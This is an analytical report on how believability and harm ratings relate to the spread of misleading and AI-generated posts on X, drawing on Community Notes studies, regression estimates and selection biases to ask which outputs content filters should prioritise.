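# Believability, harm and spread in AI-generated deception, and which outputs to filter first

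## What believability, harm and virality mean, and where filters sit

In *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts*, Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023) studied misleading tweets from 2021 and early 2022 and found that believable ones got more retweets and harmful ones got fewer. If the same holds for deceptive content made with AI, should the filters that AI companies and platforms run target content that is likely to spread or content that is likely to cause harm?

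Whoever runs a filter has to decide what it should catch first, because nobody can check everything. Even before generative models were in wide use, social media users produced misleading posts much faster than professional fact-checkers could assess them (Pröllochs, 2021, *Community-Based Fact-Checking on Twitter's Birdwatch Platform*).

### The terms

A misleading post is a social media post that fact-checkers or users have judged false or likely to mislead, whatever its author intended. It can be a deliberate hoax, an honest mistake or a joke that some readers take literally. AI-generated content is any text, image, audio or video made by a generative model, whether or not it deceives anyone.

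Believability is how readily a general audience would accept a claim as true. Harmfulness is how much damage the claim could do if people believed it and acted on it. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) counts emotional distress, physical harm and societal disruption as damage. Both are judgements, and researchers collect them from human raters or a language model.

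The raters behind the 2023 result were Twitter users who filled in a short form about each tweet they reported. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) reproduce the form in *Birdwatch*. One question was whether few or many people would believe the tweet's message if it spread widely. Another was whether the tweet might cause little or considerable harm if many people believed it. Both questions require the rater to imagine a large audience, and the harm question also requires the rater to imagine that the audience believes the tweet. In principle, then, a post should not get a lower harm rating because it is absurd or because hardly anyone has seen it. In practice, hurried volunteers may not have separated harm from believability and current reach.

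Believability and harm can vary independently, as an invented example shows. Most people would believe a false post saying that the Northgate pharmacy will close at four today for stocktaking, and the worst result would be a wasted afternoon. If the post instead said that the pharmacy had recalled its insulin and customers should stop injecting it, it would still be easy to believe, but it could kill someone. If it said customers should stop because aliens had swapped the insulin for a mind-control fluid, few would believe it, but anyone who did would be in the same danger. A post saying only that aliens shop at the pharmacy would be neither believable nor harmful. In real ratings, Drolsbach and Pröllochs measured a correlation of only 0.181 between believability and harm, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

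Virality is how far a post spreads. Researchers measure it by reposts, likes or views, which are not interchangeable. When users repost something (formerly "retweet"), they share it with their own followers, some of whom may do the same. A view only means that the post appeared on somebody's screen. Drolsbach and colleagues found that on X (formerly Twitter), misleading posts from verified accounts got more views than comparable posts from unverified accounts, but fewer reposts and likes.

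Anyone who reads a text can judge its believability and harmfulness before it goes online, but they can only forecast its virality, because the text hasn't spread yet.

### How Community Notes works

Much of the evidence about which misleading posts spread comes from Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate notes on misleading posts. Twitter launched it in January 2021 as a US pilot called Birdwatch and renamed it in late 2022.

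Volunteers write Community Notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), they need at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under its rules. Newcomers start by rating other people's notes. Once their ratings have matched the eventual verdicts often enough, they can write notes on any post. Each note classifies the post as misleading or not misleading and explains why, usually with a link to a source.

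At first only other contributors can see the note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm decides whether everyone else gets to see it. A simple majority is not enough, because one political camp could then outvote the other. The algorithm instead fits this equation, which Wojcik and colleagues introduced, to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

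The algorithm estimates the viewpoint of each rater and note as a positive or negative number, using the pattern of past ratings and no data on anyone's politics. When a rater and a note have the same sign, their product is positive and the equation predicts a better rating. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the praise and the note's own helpfulness score stays low. The viewpoint term can't account for praise from both sides, so that praise raises the helpfulness score. A note that scores at least 0.40 and passes some further checks gets the status "Helpful", and X displays it under the post. The status can change for two weeks after the note is written, and then it locks.

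The scoring also puts new notes at a disadvantage. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it works as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. A note whose ratings average 0.6 above what leniency and viewpoint would predict scores about 0.32 after ten ratings and stays hidden. After twenty ratings with the same average, it scores 0.41 and can appear.

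Mohammadi and colleagues found that only 8.3% of notes reached Helpful status over the first four years, and only 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note received a helpful one. The notes that did appear took 26 hours on average. AI has since increased the supply of notes. X has allowed AI note writers since September 2025, though human contributors still rate the notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI writer, built by the Community Notes team, wrote 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status in June 2026.

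A post enters the data only if somebody flags it, which is a problem for studying deception. A contributor has to see the post, doubt it and decide to write a note. Contributors mostly find posts while using the site normally, so they write more often about accounts that they or their contacts follow. Pröllochs found that tweets by influential politicians were especially likely to attract notes in the pilot. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of posts for which users had requested a note, found that posts about entertainment or finance were more likely to get one, as were posts that made definite claims. How misleading a post was, as estimated by a language model, also mattered.

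Researchers who keep only posts with a displayed note, as Drolsbach and colleagues did, narrow the sample a second time. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for Helpful status at ten ratings, and notes on little-seen posts rarely get that many. Displayed notes also provide no comparison group of sound posts, because *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that notes vouching for a post cannot become Helpful. The data are therefore good for comparing flagged posts with each other, but they are a poor guide to how much deception there is, and they don't cover lies sent by private message.

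X has since removed the questions about belief and harm from the form, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025) noted, so later researchers have had to get those ratings elsewhere. Drolsbach and colleagues had Gemma 3, a Google language model, grade each post low, medium or high for believability and harm. "Believable" in the 2023 study is therefore the opinion of the person who objected to the tweet, while in the later study it is a model's estimate of what a general audience would accept.

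### How to read the regressions

Both studies use negative binomial regression to relate these ratings to repost counts. A regression estimates how an outcome differs with one attribute of a post while holding the other measured attributes, such as the author's follower count, fixed. The negative binomial model suits repost counts because their variance is far larger than their mean, whereas the simplest model for counts, the Poisson, assumes the two are equal.

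The model adds up contributions on a logarithmic scale:

log(expected reposts) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an attribute and each b is its coefficient. For a yes-or-no attribute, x is 1 if the post has it and 0 if it does not. Going from 0 to 1 adds b to the logarithm of the expected number of reposts, which multiplies the expected number by e to the power b (e is about 2.718). A positive coefficient means more reposts, a negative one means fewer, and zero means no change. If a yes-or-no attribute is the only one in the model, the multiplier is the average count for the group with the attribute divided by the average count for the group without it, as the University of Virginia Library's *Getting Started with Negative Binomial Regression Modeling* shows with a Poisson model.

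Drolsbach and colleagues found that, among misleading posts, a negative tone was associated with more reposts but fewer views than a neutral tone. They estimated a coefficient of 0.235 for reposts. Since e to the power 0.235 is about 1.265, a negative post can expect 26.5% more reposts than an otherwise identical neutral one. For views, the coefficient was −0.102, which gives a multiplier of 0.903, or roughly 10% fewer views.

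The effects of different attributes multiply. Attaching a video had a coefficient of 0.377, which means 46% more reposts than a post without media. For a negative post with a video, the expected number of reposts is therefore 1.265 × 1.458 times the baseline, or 84% more. Adding the percentages would give 72%. Both studies rescaled quantities such as follower counts, so the coefficients for these describe a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely accounts vary.

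None of this establishes a cause, because negative posts may differ from neutral ones in ways the model leaves out, and people could be responding to those differences. The multiplier also describes averages, so any single post can do far better or worse.

### Where a filter can sit and what it can do

A provider-side filter is a classifier or monitor that the company operating an AI model runs on requests, outputs and accounts. One angry restaurant review looks like any other, but a request for forty of them in the voices of forty different customers reveals an intent to deceive. The account's history may reveal more. Once the user copies the text, the company normally cannot tell how many people, if any, it reaches. Its filter works on the model's output distribution, meaning the mix of things the model produces across all its uses, before anyone chooses what to publish.

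A platform-side filter is a classifier, label or review queue run by the service on which the content appears. The platform can see the audience a post reaches. To predict which posts will earn a displayed note, Miller and colleagues used counts of reposts, replies, likes, quotes, bookmarks and views, along with the author's followers, posting history and record of earlier notes. They drew all of it from X's public interface and their own records, so the platform has at least that much data. But the platform usually can't see the request that produced the content. The forty reviews may arrive from forty accounts, with nothing to show that one person requested them all in one sitting.

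The line between the two is not always clear. SpaceXAI, whose staff run Community Notes, also makes the Grok language models, and a company in that position could in principle link a request to the resulting post. At the other extreme, someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer faces no provider-side filter.

A filter can lead to four kinds of action. Blocking means that the AI company refuses the request or withholds the output, or that the platform removes the post. Labelling leaves the content in place and adds information to it. A Community Note is a label, though users write it, and X takes no action of its own against a post with a note unless the post breaks X's rules. Labels can still slow a post's spread. In a randomised test on Twitter in the summer of 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that users who could see the notes retweeted the tweets with notes 28 to 30%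 less often than users who could not.

Demoting a post means ranking it lower in people's feeds so that fewer of them see it. Chatbot providers usually can't do this because they don't have a feed. The last option is to queue the item for human review, where a person decides what to do with it. An AI company can queue a suspicious account as well as a single output.

It makes sense to demand more certainty before blocking an output than before labelling it, because people can still read a joke that was wrongly labelled. Human reviewers catch some of these errors, but they are scarce, so someone has to decide what they look at first. Drolsbach and Pröllochs suggested that platforms use findings like theirs to set priorities for expert fact-checkers.

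Sorting the review queue by views may well put the false pharmacy closing time first, while sorting by harmfulness may leave reviewers reading alarming posts that nobody opened. Expected harm combines the two measures by multiplying the number of views an item will get by the average harm per view. Researchers have measured something close to it for vaccine stories on Facebook. A platform can count the views so far and project the rest, but an AI company has to estimate both factors from the request, the output and the account.

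## The original finding from misleading tweets of 2021 and 2022

Drolsbach and Pröllochs downloaded all 20,218 notes that 3,257 contributors wrote in Birdwatch's pilot phase between the launch on 23 January 2021 and the end of February 2022. When contributors disagreed about a tweet, the researchers used the majority's judgment. They dropped tweets on which contributors split evenly and tweets that contributors considered not misleading, which left 13,732 tweets.

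Tweets with notes had about 1.24 notes each, so at least three-quarters of them had a single note. For most of the sample, the labels "misleading", "believable" and "harmful" are therefore one volunteer's opinion, and volunteers made mistakes. Pröllochs gives the example of an early note that wrongly dismissed a tweet about a radio show as fiction. Other contributors voted the note unhelpful by 21 to 3. Drolsbach and Pröllochs did not limit their main analysis to notes that others found helpful, but they got similar results when they used the helpfulness votes to choose between several notes on the same tweet.

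The questions about belief and harm had no middle answers. A copy of the public note data on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, shows that in January 2021 one contributor chose "believable by many" and "considerable harm" for a fabricated image of a Black Lives Matter tweet. In June 2022 another chose "believable by many" and "little harm" for a tweet about tax credits for Teslas.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs looked up how many retweets each tweet had and ran the kind of negative binomial regression described above. They controlled for how many followers the author had, how many accounts the author followed, how old the account was, whether Twitter had verified it, and how positive or negative the tweet's wording was. They also controlled for the month of the tweet, since older tweets have had longer to collect retweets. They did not control for topic or for attached images and videos.

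The pilot suited this purpose well because ordinary users did not see notes under tweets, so the notes could hardly have slowed the spread that the researchers were trying to measure. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, compares the roughly 3,250 contributors in early 2022 with 41.5 million daily users in the US.

### Believability outweighed harm

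A believable tweet could expect about 3.17 times as many retweets as an otherwise similar tweet that contributors thought few would believe (coefficient 1.154). The difference for verified accounts was smaller, at about 2.6 times as many retweets as unverified ones. Harmful tweets could expect 41% fewer retweets (coefficient −0.533). Chance alone would rarely produce coefficients this far from zero.

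Multiplying the two effects gives the expected retweets for each combination of ratings, relative to a tweet that is neither believable nor harmful. The last column is an estimate of how many tweets fall into each group.

| Rating | Expected retweets | Approximate number of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Believable only | 3.17 | 3,030 |
| Believable and harmful | 1.86 | 9,900 |
| Neither | 1 | 460 |
| Harmful only | 0.59 | 340 |

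Drolsbach and Pröllochs do not give these group sizes, but the sizes can be calculated from their other figures. Contributors rated 94.2% of the tweets believable and 74.6% harmful. If the two ratings were unrelated, 0.942 × 0.746, or 70.3%, of the tweets would be rated both. The correlation of 0.181 adds 1.8 percentage points, for a total of 72.1%. Subtraction then gives the sizes of the other three groups.

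A believable harmful tweet would therefore be expected to get 86% more retweets than an implausible harmless one. In the pharmacy example, the false insulin recall would get more retweets than the story about aliens shopping there, but far fewer than the wrong closing time. Harm would have had to cut retweets by 68% to cancel out the advantage of being believable.

Multiplying the effects assumes that harm reduces retweets by the same proportion whether or not a tweet is believable. Drolsbach and Pröllochs checked this by adding an interaction term, an extra coefficient that applies only to tweets rated both believable and harmful. The estimate was 0.038, which would raise the expected retweets of those tweets by about 4%, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.796).

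That support is weaker than it sounds, because a coefficient of 0.038 with that p-value implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval for the extra multiplier of roughly 0.78 to 1.39. The penalty for harm could be quite a bit larger or smaller for believable tweets than for implausible ones, and a sample with only about 800 implausible tweets would be too small to show the difference.

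### Most retweets still went to tweets rated harmful

Drolsbach and Pröllochs conclude that the most viral misleading posts are often not the ones that threaten public safety. But their averages show that harmful posts still accounted for a substantial share of the spread, because contributors rated so many of the tweets harmful.

Tweets rated harmful averaged 1,607 retweets, and the others averaged 1,832. Harmful tweets made up 74.6% of the sample, so they contributed about 1,199 retweets per sampled tweet (0.746 × 1,607), while the others contributed about 465 (0.254 × 1,832). Harmful tweets therefore drew 72% of the sample's retweets.

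This figure is approximate because the paper's averages are not fully consistent. The calculation implies an overall average of 1,664 retweets per tweet, but the paper gives 1,724. It also gives a total of 26.81 million retweets, which at that average would mean about 15,550 tweets, not 13,732. Perhaps some of the summary figures describe the sample before the final round of filtering. Dividing by 1,724 would put the harmful share at 70%, so the discrepancy makes little difference here.

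In these raw averages, harmful tweets got only 12% fewer retweets than harmless ones, compared with 41% fewer in the regression. The two figures differ partly because harmful tweets were more often believable. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the other controls, because harmful tweets seem to have come more often from the kinds of accounts that get many retweets anyway. The 41% is an estimate for tweets from similar accounts, while the 12% describes the tweets that people actually saw. Even if harmful tweets had got 41% fewer retweets per tweet, they would still have drawn about 63% of all retweets.

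### What the ratings measured

Contributors gave the two ratings while writing a note that called the tweet misleading. People who take the trouble to write a note have a reason to think the tweet matters, and "believable by many" and "considerable harm" are the answers that justify the effort. That may be why they rated 94.2% of the tweets believable. The 217% depends on comparing those tweets with the remaining 5.8%, roughly 800 tweets that even the note's writer thought would fool few people.

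Drolsbach and Pröllochs checked the contributors' ratings against those of seven English speakers in the US, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The seven rated 150 of the tweets from 1 to 5 for believability and harm. Tweets that contributors had called believable averaged 3.61 for believability, and the others averaged 3.25. Tweets that contributors had called harmful averaged 3.50 for harm, and the others averaged 3.02. The participants thus tended to agree with the contributors, and the differences were statistically significant.

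But the differences are small, and the outsiders often disagreed with each other. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.27 for believability and 0.43 for harm. The tweets that contributors considered hard to believe still scored above the midpoint of 3. It is odd that a believability gap of about a third of a point accompanied a threefold difference in retweets.

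Contributors may have judged believability partly by popularity. Twitter shows the number of retweets below each tweet, and a contributor who saw 20,000 of them had good reason to answer that many people would believe the tweet. Popularity would then have caused the rating, at least in part, and the true effect of believability would be smaller than 217%. This can't explain the result for harm, because if contributors had inferred harm from popularity, the tweets they rated harmful would have had more retweets, not fewer.

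The two ratings may also overlap. *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) counts believability and likelihood of spread among five dimensions of harm in its proposed framework for deciding what to fact-check. When Full Fact estimates how much harm a claim could do, it also asks whether enough people would believe the claim and whether they would be able and motivated to act on it. A contributor who thought this way would mark an absurd claim as harmless no matter what it told people to do.

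The group sizes in the table fit this suspicion. Contributors rated about 77% of the believable tweets harmful, but only about 43% of the implausible ones. The correlation of 0.181 also understates the overlap. When one rating applies to 94.2% of tweets and the other to 74.6%, the correlation can't exceed about 0.43, even if every harmful tweet is also believable. A regression can separate overlapping ratings, but it needs tweets on which they differ, and contributors rated only about 340 tweets harmful but implausible.

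### Which tweets got into the data

Contributors choose which tweets to write notes on, and their choices can create a link between harm and retweets where none exists. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless misleading tweets. In each group, 100 tweets get 1,000 retweets each and the other 900 get ten each. Contributors write notes on all the popular tweets. Among the obscure ones, they write notes on 20% of the harmful tweets, because those worry them, and on 10% of the harmless tweets.

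The harmful tweets with notes then average 364 retweets, and the harmless ones average 531. A researcher who saw only tweets with notes would find that harmful ones got 32% fewer retweets, even though harmful and harmless tweets spread equally well. This kind of selection could produce much of the 41% gap.

For believability, this selection by contributors would probably work in the other direction. If contributors ignore absurd tweets unless they are popular, the absurd tweets in the data will be unusually popular, and the advantage of believable tweets will look smaller than it is. Drolsbach and Pröllochs acknowledge that their sample may not represent misleading posts in general and call for more research on how contributors choose tweets.

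Earlier research reviewed in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that contributors tend to pick tweets by their political opponents and by accounts with many followers. The accounts tweeting in the 2023 study had 1.39 million followers on average, and almost half were verified. The sample therefore consists mostly of tweets by prominent people, and "considerable harm" may sometimes have meant that the tweet helped the contributor's political opponents.

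Contributors' choice of which posts to check seems to have changed another result from the same pilot. Studies that rely on professional fact-checkers usually find that false posts spread further than true ones, but Chuai and colleagues note that misleading posts in the Birdwatch data got fewer retweets than truthful ones. They attribute this partly to contributors' preference for checking influential accounts.

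A few very active contributors could also have distorted the results. Up to the end of July 2021, the account with the most notes published earthquake predictions, and Pröllochs found that only three people had written its 257 notes. Drolsbach and Pröllochs therefore ran a version of the model that allowed for differences between individual contributors, and the main results held.

Twitter deleted tweets that broke its rules. If it deleted harmful tweets early, and those tweets stayed in the data with the few retweets they had by then, harmful tweets would appear less popular for reasons unrelated to what users like to share.

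Twitter did remove many tweets early. In its transparency report for the first half of 2021, Twitter said it had made users take down 4.7 million tweets. Of these, 68% had received fewer than 100 impressions, or views, and another 24% between 100 and 1,000. For the second half of the year, Twitter's *Sharing our latest transparency update, marking decade long commitment* puts the shares at 71% and 21%. These figures cover every kind of rule-breaking, so they don't show how many of the tweets were misleading.

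Most deleted tweets, however, were probably missing from the study. Drolsbach and Pröllochs had to look up each tweet in Twitter's historical records to get its retweet count, and researchers usually can't retrieve a tweet once it is gone. In their own data, Chuai and colleagues could retrieve only 3,872 of 4,686 tweets with helpful notes, or 82.6%. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that deleted posts drop out of the public data along with their notes.

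The effect on the results depends on which tweets went missing. If they were harmful tweets that would never have spread far, losing them raised the average for harmful tweets, and the true gap is wider than 41%. If Twitter stopped harmful tweets that were about to go viral, or suspended the accounts most likely to post them, its moderation caused part of the gap. Both are plausible. Most of the deleted tweets had hardly been seen, but the 8% with more than 1,000 impressions in the first half of 2021 come to about 376,000, many times the size of the sample. Twitter had also suspended one of the ten accounts with the most notes in Pröllochs's data. Any harmful tweets that Twitter left up but showed to fewer people would have stayed in the data with lower counts.

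Nobody has published a count of the missing tweets by harm rating, so the size of this bias is unknown. It could affect the harm result more than the believability result. The effect of believability is larger, and the main threat to that result is that contributors may have judged tweets by their popularity.

### Why people might share plausible or harmless claims

Drolsbach and Pröllochs suggest a psychological explanation for each result but tested neither. For believability, they draw on research suggesting that people use social media mostly for enjoyment. If sharing a claim is less fun when you don't believe it, implausible claims will get fewer retweets.

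But people also enjoy sharing things they know are absurd, so the same motive could favour implausible claims. The Birdwatch data are poor evidence on this because contributors rarely wrote notes about jokes. Satire made up only 3% of the reasons Pröllochs counted for calling a tweet misleading.

Believability can't fully explain why claims spread either, since many believable claims are too dull to share. Most people would believe the wrong closing time for the Northgate pharmacy, but few would pass it on. In experiments, people were more willing to share news they considered accurate, but also news that would be interesting if true. They rated fake news as less accurate than real news but more interesting if true. Drolsbach and Pröllochs did not measure how interesting the tweets were, so they could not separate the effect of interest from the effects of believability and harm.

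Their explanation for the effect of harm is that threats capture attention. People may look more carefully at a claim that could hurt someone, notice that it is false and decide not to share it. This assumes that closer attention makes people better at spotting falsehoods and that spotting a falsehood stops them from sharing it, but retweet counts can't confirm either assumption.

Attention to threats could just as well increase sharing. Someone who half believes that the pharmacy's insulin is dangerous has a strong reason to warn friends with diabetes, and such a danger would be very interesting if it were real. An experiment could test the explanation by showing people harmful and harmless false claims that are equally believable and interesting, then measuring which ones they recognise as false and which they share. Until someone does that, selection by contributors and deletion by Twitter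 explain the lower retweet counts of harmful tweets at least as well.

### Later notes no longer have the ratings

Researchers can't repeat the study on recent notes because X no longer asks for the two ratings. Full Fact dates the change to 2024, but the notes suggest it happened in late 2022. In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a note from 8 October 2022 has both ratings, but both fields are blank in notes from 5 November 2022 onwards that mark a tweet as misleading. They are also blank in an August 2023 note on the Birdwatch Archive (2023), a website that displays the public note data.

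Birdwatch's old data guide, *Download Data*, explains that when Birdwatch dropped a question from its form, it kept the matching column but stopped filling it in. In its current instructions for submitting notes by software, X asks for a classification, the reasons for it and a source, but not for a rating of believability or harm.

The 2023 study did not cover the notes from March to early October 2022, which would allow one more test with the original questions. This test would be worth doing because at least one of the study's smaller results was not repeated in later data. Tweets with more positive wording got slightly more retweets in the pilot, but negative posts got more in the study by Drolsbach and colleagues, which covers 2023 to 2025.

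## AI-generated misleading posts on X from 2023 to 2025

Drolsbach and colleagues have come closest to repeating the 2023 study on AI-generated content. They collected 94,343 helpful notes on 82,076 posts from January 2023 to January 2025 and looked up each post's reposts, likes and views. The posts are in more than 50 languages, and about half are in English, whereas the Birdwatch pilot ran only in the US.

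The researchers used the notes, not the posts themselves, to identify AI-generated content. Gemma 3 classified each note by whether it referred to something made with AI. A post counted as AI-generated if at least one of its helpful notes did, which was true of 6,024 posts, or 7.33%. Gemma 3 then graded every post for believability and harm, using its text and any images. For videos, the model received only still frames, so a cloned voice could not have raised a post's believability grade.

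### What the AI-generated posts looked like

| Share of posts with | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Low believability | 76.83% | 61.50% |
| Low harm | 38.13% | 27.61% |
| Negative tone | 60.56% | 72.25% |
| An image | 54.17% | 43.10% |
| A video | 33.10% | 26.48% |
| No media | 12.63% | 30.16% |

The AI-generated posts were also more often about entertainment and less often about health. Most seem to have been pictures or clips that few people would believe, but Gemma 3 rated about 62% of the AI-generated posts medium or high for harm.

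But a post entered the AI group only if a contributor recognised the AI content and said so in a note, and bad fakes are easier to recognise than good ones. A convincing AI image might have received no note, or a note that disputed the claim without mentioning AI, which would have put the post in the other group. The AI group's low believability is therefore partly a result of how the researchers defined the group.

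The problem is worse for text. Suppose someone had used a chatbot to write the false post about an insulin recall at the Northgate pharmacy. A contributor could check with the pharmacy and write that there was no recall, but would have no way of knowing that a chatbot wrote the post, so it would count as an ordinary misleading post. Only about one in eight posts in the AI group had no image or video, and some of those linked to media elsewhere. The study therefore mainly covers AI images and videos that people recognised as AI-generated, and its comparison group contains an unknown amount of AI-written text.

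### How far they spread

The AI-generated posts averaged 2.80 million views, 40% more than the other posts' 2.00 million, and 14,320 likes, 48% more than the others' 9,688. They made up 7.33% of the posts but drew about 10% of the views.

Much of the gap in engagement comes from other differences between the groups. The regression controls for topic, tone, believability, harm, media type, month, and the poster's follower count, number of accounts followed, account age and verification. With these held fixed, AI-generated posts got modestly more engagement: 15.9% more reposts, 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more views. Posts with a video got about 46% more reposts, whether or not the video was made with AI.

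The size of the AI effect also depends on which posts are compared. Contributors can tick a box on the note form to report manipulated media. When Drolsbach and colleagues added that box as a control, the estimate for AI rose to 20% more reposts, while a ticked box was associated with 6% fewer. An AI-generated post with the box ticked would be expected to get about 12% more reposts and 5% more views than a similar post that was not AI-generated and did not have the box ticked.

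Popular posts may also have been more likely to be classified as AI. A million viewers are probably more likely than a few hundred to include someone who notices a sixth finger in an image. Popular posts may also collect more notes, and a single note mentioning AI was enough to put a post in the AI group. Both effects would make AI content look more viral than it is. Running an AI-image detector on all 82,076 posts would give a label that doesn't depend on the audience, though detectors also make errors.

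### Harmful posts got more reposts but fewer views

In the 2023 study, believable tweets got about three times as many retweets and harmful ones got 41% fewer. The later study's results, shown in the table, were quite different. The table compares posts with each rating to otherwise similar posts rated low on the same scale. It covers misleading posts of every kind, not just those made with AI.

| Rating | Reposts | Likes | Views |
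|---|---|---|---|
| Medium believability | −11% | −22% | −16% |
| High believability | −4% | −16% | −9% |
| Medium harm | +7% | −18% | −8% |
| High harm | +49% | −12% | −8% |

The percentages come from a version of the model limited to the 81,282 posts for which Gemma 3 was highly confident about whether the note referred to AI. The version with the manipulated-media box gives almost the same results. All the differences are statistically significant except the 4% for highly believable posts.

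Believability thus went from a large advantage to a small disadvantage. Oddly, posts of medium believability did worse on all three measures than highly believable ones. Very harmful posts got 50% more reposts than similar posts of low harm, but fewer likes and views.

Dividing the repost figure by the view figure (1.487 / 0.919) shows that very harmful posts got about 62% more reposts per view. People may repost a warning about insulin because they want their friends to see it, but feel strange "liking" it. This is a guess, because the study did not examine motives. The higher repost rate fits the idea that people share threatening claims to warn others. It fits badly with Drolsbach and Pröllochs's suggestion that people look harder at threatening claims and so share fewer false ones.

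The extra reposts did not lead to extra views. X's ranking system strongly affects how often a post appears, and it may have shown these posts to fewer people for reasons the regression doesn't capture. Drolsbach and colleagues suspect that ranking affected another result, in which verified accounts got 88% more views than comparable unverified ones but 41% fewer reposts.

Views matter more than reposts for estimating expected harm. An 8% difference in views is small compared with the expected difference in damage between a post rated high for harm and one rated low. The later data on views therefore give little reason to think that harmful posts can be ignored because they don't spread.

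### Why the results differ from 2023

Much of the disagreement about believability may come from the raters' different thresholds for calling a post believable. Contributors in the pilot called 94.2% of tweets believable, so the 2023 regression compared the least plausible 6% with everything else. Gemma 3 rated about 63% of posts low, so the later regression compared the most plausible 37% with the rest.

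Suppose that contributors and Gemma 3 would rank posts in the same order, that the two samples are alike, and that the 2023 result is correct. Gemma 3's low group then contains all the absurd posts, but they make up less than a tenth of it. If each absurd post gets one unit of reposts, every other post gets 3.17 units. The low group therefore averages about 2.97 units, compared with 3.17 for posts rated medium or high. A 217% advantage would appear as about 7% in the later study.

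The later estimates of −11% and −4% are still slightly lower than that. Perhaps absurd claims spread poorly, but once a claim is somewhat plausible, making it more plausible has little effect on its spread.

Another difference is that contributors could see retweet counts, while Gemma 3 rated only the text and media. The effect of believability was smaller when the rater couldn't see the counts, as expected if popularity influenced the 2023 ratings.

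The harm result is harder to explain. Contributors called 74.6% of tweets harmful, and Gemma 3 rated about 72% of posts medium or high in harm. These shares are nearly the same, so using three harm levels instead of two can't have changed the result from 41% fewer reposts to between 7% and 49% more. Random errors by Gemma 3 can't easily explain the reversal either, because they would normally pull an effect towards zero without reversing it.

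The later model controls for topic and media, which the 2023 model did not, but these extra controls don't help explain the difference in results either. In the later data, posts about politics got 13% more reposts than posts on miscellaneous subjects, posts about crime got 21% more, and posts about business got 25% fewer. If political and crime posts are also more often rated harmful, as seems likely, leaving out topic would make harmful posts appear to get even more reposts.

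The notes themselves may also have changed what people shared, but they appeared too late for this to explain the reversal. Ordinary users couldn't see notes under tweets during the pilot, while every post in the later study eventually had a note on display. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kankham and Hou found notes particularly effective against rumours that people hope are true. For rumours that people fear, showing related news articles worked better. If notes mostly slow down hopeful rumours, frightening ones will seem to spread better by comparison. However, according to research by Renault and colleagues in the same review, a post has typically reached 80% of its total audience by the time its note appears, so the note can affect only the last fifth.

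Requiring a helpful note also makes posts on divisive subjects less likely to enter the data, because contributors with opposing views agree less often about those subjects. *The trust consensus paradox*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, examined notes on roughly 27,000 posts. About half of the notes concerned soft news such as culture and lifestyle, while accurate notes about politically charged events often went unpublished.

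Some very harmful posts are missing for this reason. Full Fact cites research by the think tank Demos on false rumours that fuelled riots in Britain after the 2024 Southport attack. In Demos's dataset, 78.9% of posts had no visible note. The harmful and inaccurate posts without a note have since had 67.6 million views.

This selection could exaggerate how often harmful posts were reposted, though the view counts give little sign of it. A note on a divisive post may need many ratings before it counts as helpful, and popular posts attract more raters, so the harmful posts in the data could be unusually popular. They should then also have had unusually many views, but they had slightly fewer than other posts. To exaggerate reposts without also raising views, selection would have to favour posts with many reposts per view, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

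The platform had also changed. Twitter moderated harmful tweets more heavily in 2021, which may partly explain why they got fewer reposts in the earlier study. It stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 claims in November 2022, before the later study begins. If Twitter had been limiting the spread of harmful tweets that people wanted to share, reposts of those tweets would have risen once it stopped.

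Changes on the platform have clearly reversed at least one result. Verified accounts got about 2.6 times as many retweets as unverified ones in the pilot and 41% fewer in the later study. Between the two studies, verification changed from a mark given mainly to prominent accounts to one that users could buy with a subscription. The meaning of "harmful" may also have changed, since the contributors mostly judged American tweets from a pandemic, while Gemma 3 classified posts from around the world.

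The change of rater and the change in the platform are thus the best explanations for the harm result, and the published data can't separate them. Having Gemma 3 rate the 13,732 tweets from the pilot would help. If the tweets it rated harmful also got fewer retweets, the platform or the audience must have changed since. If they got more, the model's harm ratings measure something different from the contributors'.

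### How much depends on the model that does the rating

Drolsbach and colleagues changed the model they used to rate posts between versions of their paper. In the first version, from May 2025, they used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to rate only 3,000 of the 91,452 posts they had collected. GPT-4 Turbo rated 45% of the AI-generated posts highly believable. In the revised version, Gemma 3 gave that rating to about 6%.

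Chance in sampling 3,000 posts can't explain a difference that large. The other ratings also differed widely between the two models. GPT-4 Turbo rated 32% of AI-generated posts and 30% of the others low in believability, while Gemma 3 rated 77% and 62% low. GPT-4 Turbo rated 66% of AI-generated posts and 62% of the others low in harm, while Gemma 3 rated 38% and 28% low.

Gemma 3 rated misleading posts as less believable but more harmful than GPT-4 Turbo did. The only comparison that came out the same way in both versions was harm, with AI-generated posts rated somewhat less harmful than the others. The first version found almost no difference in average believability between the two groups, so the finding that AI-generated posts are less believable depends on Gemma 3's ratings. A table in the first version's supplement also contradicts the paper's text, listing 58% of AI-generated posts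 and 31% of the others as believable.

The researchers checked the new ratings against human judgement. Three trained coders compared 100 pairs of posts for each attribute. For harm, each pair had one post that the model had rated low and one that it had rated high, and the coders picked the more harmful one. Across all the attributes checked, which included topic and tone, the coders agreed with the model in 83% to 99% of cases on average.

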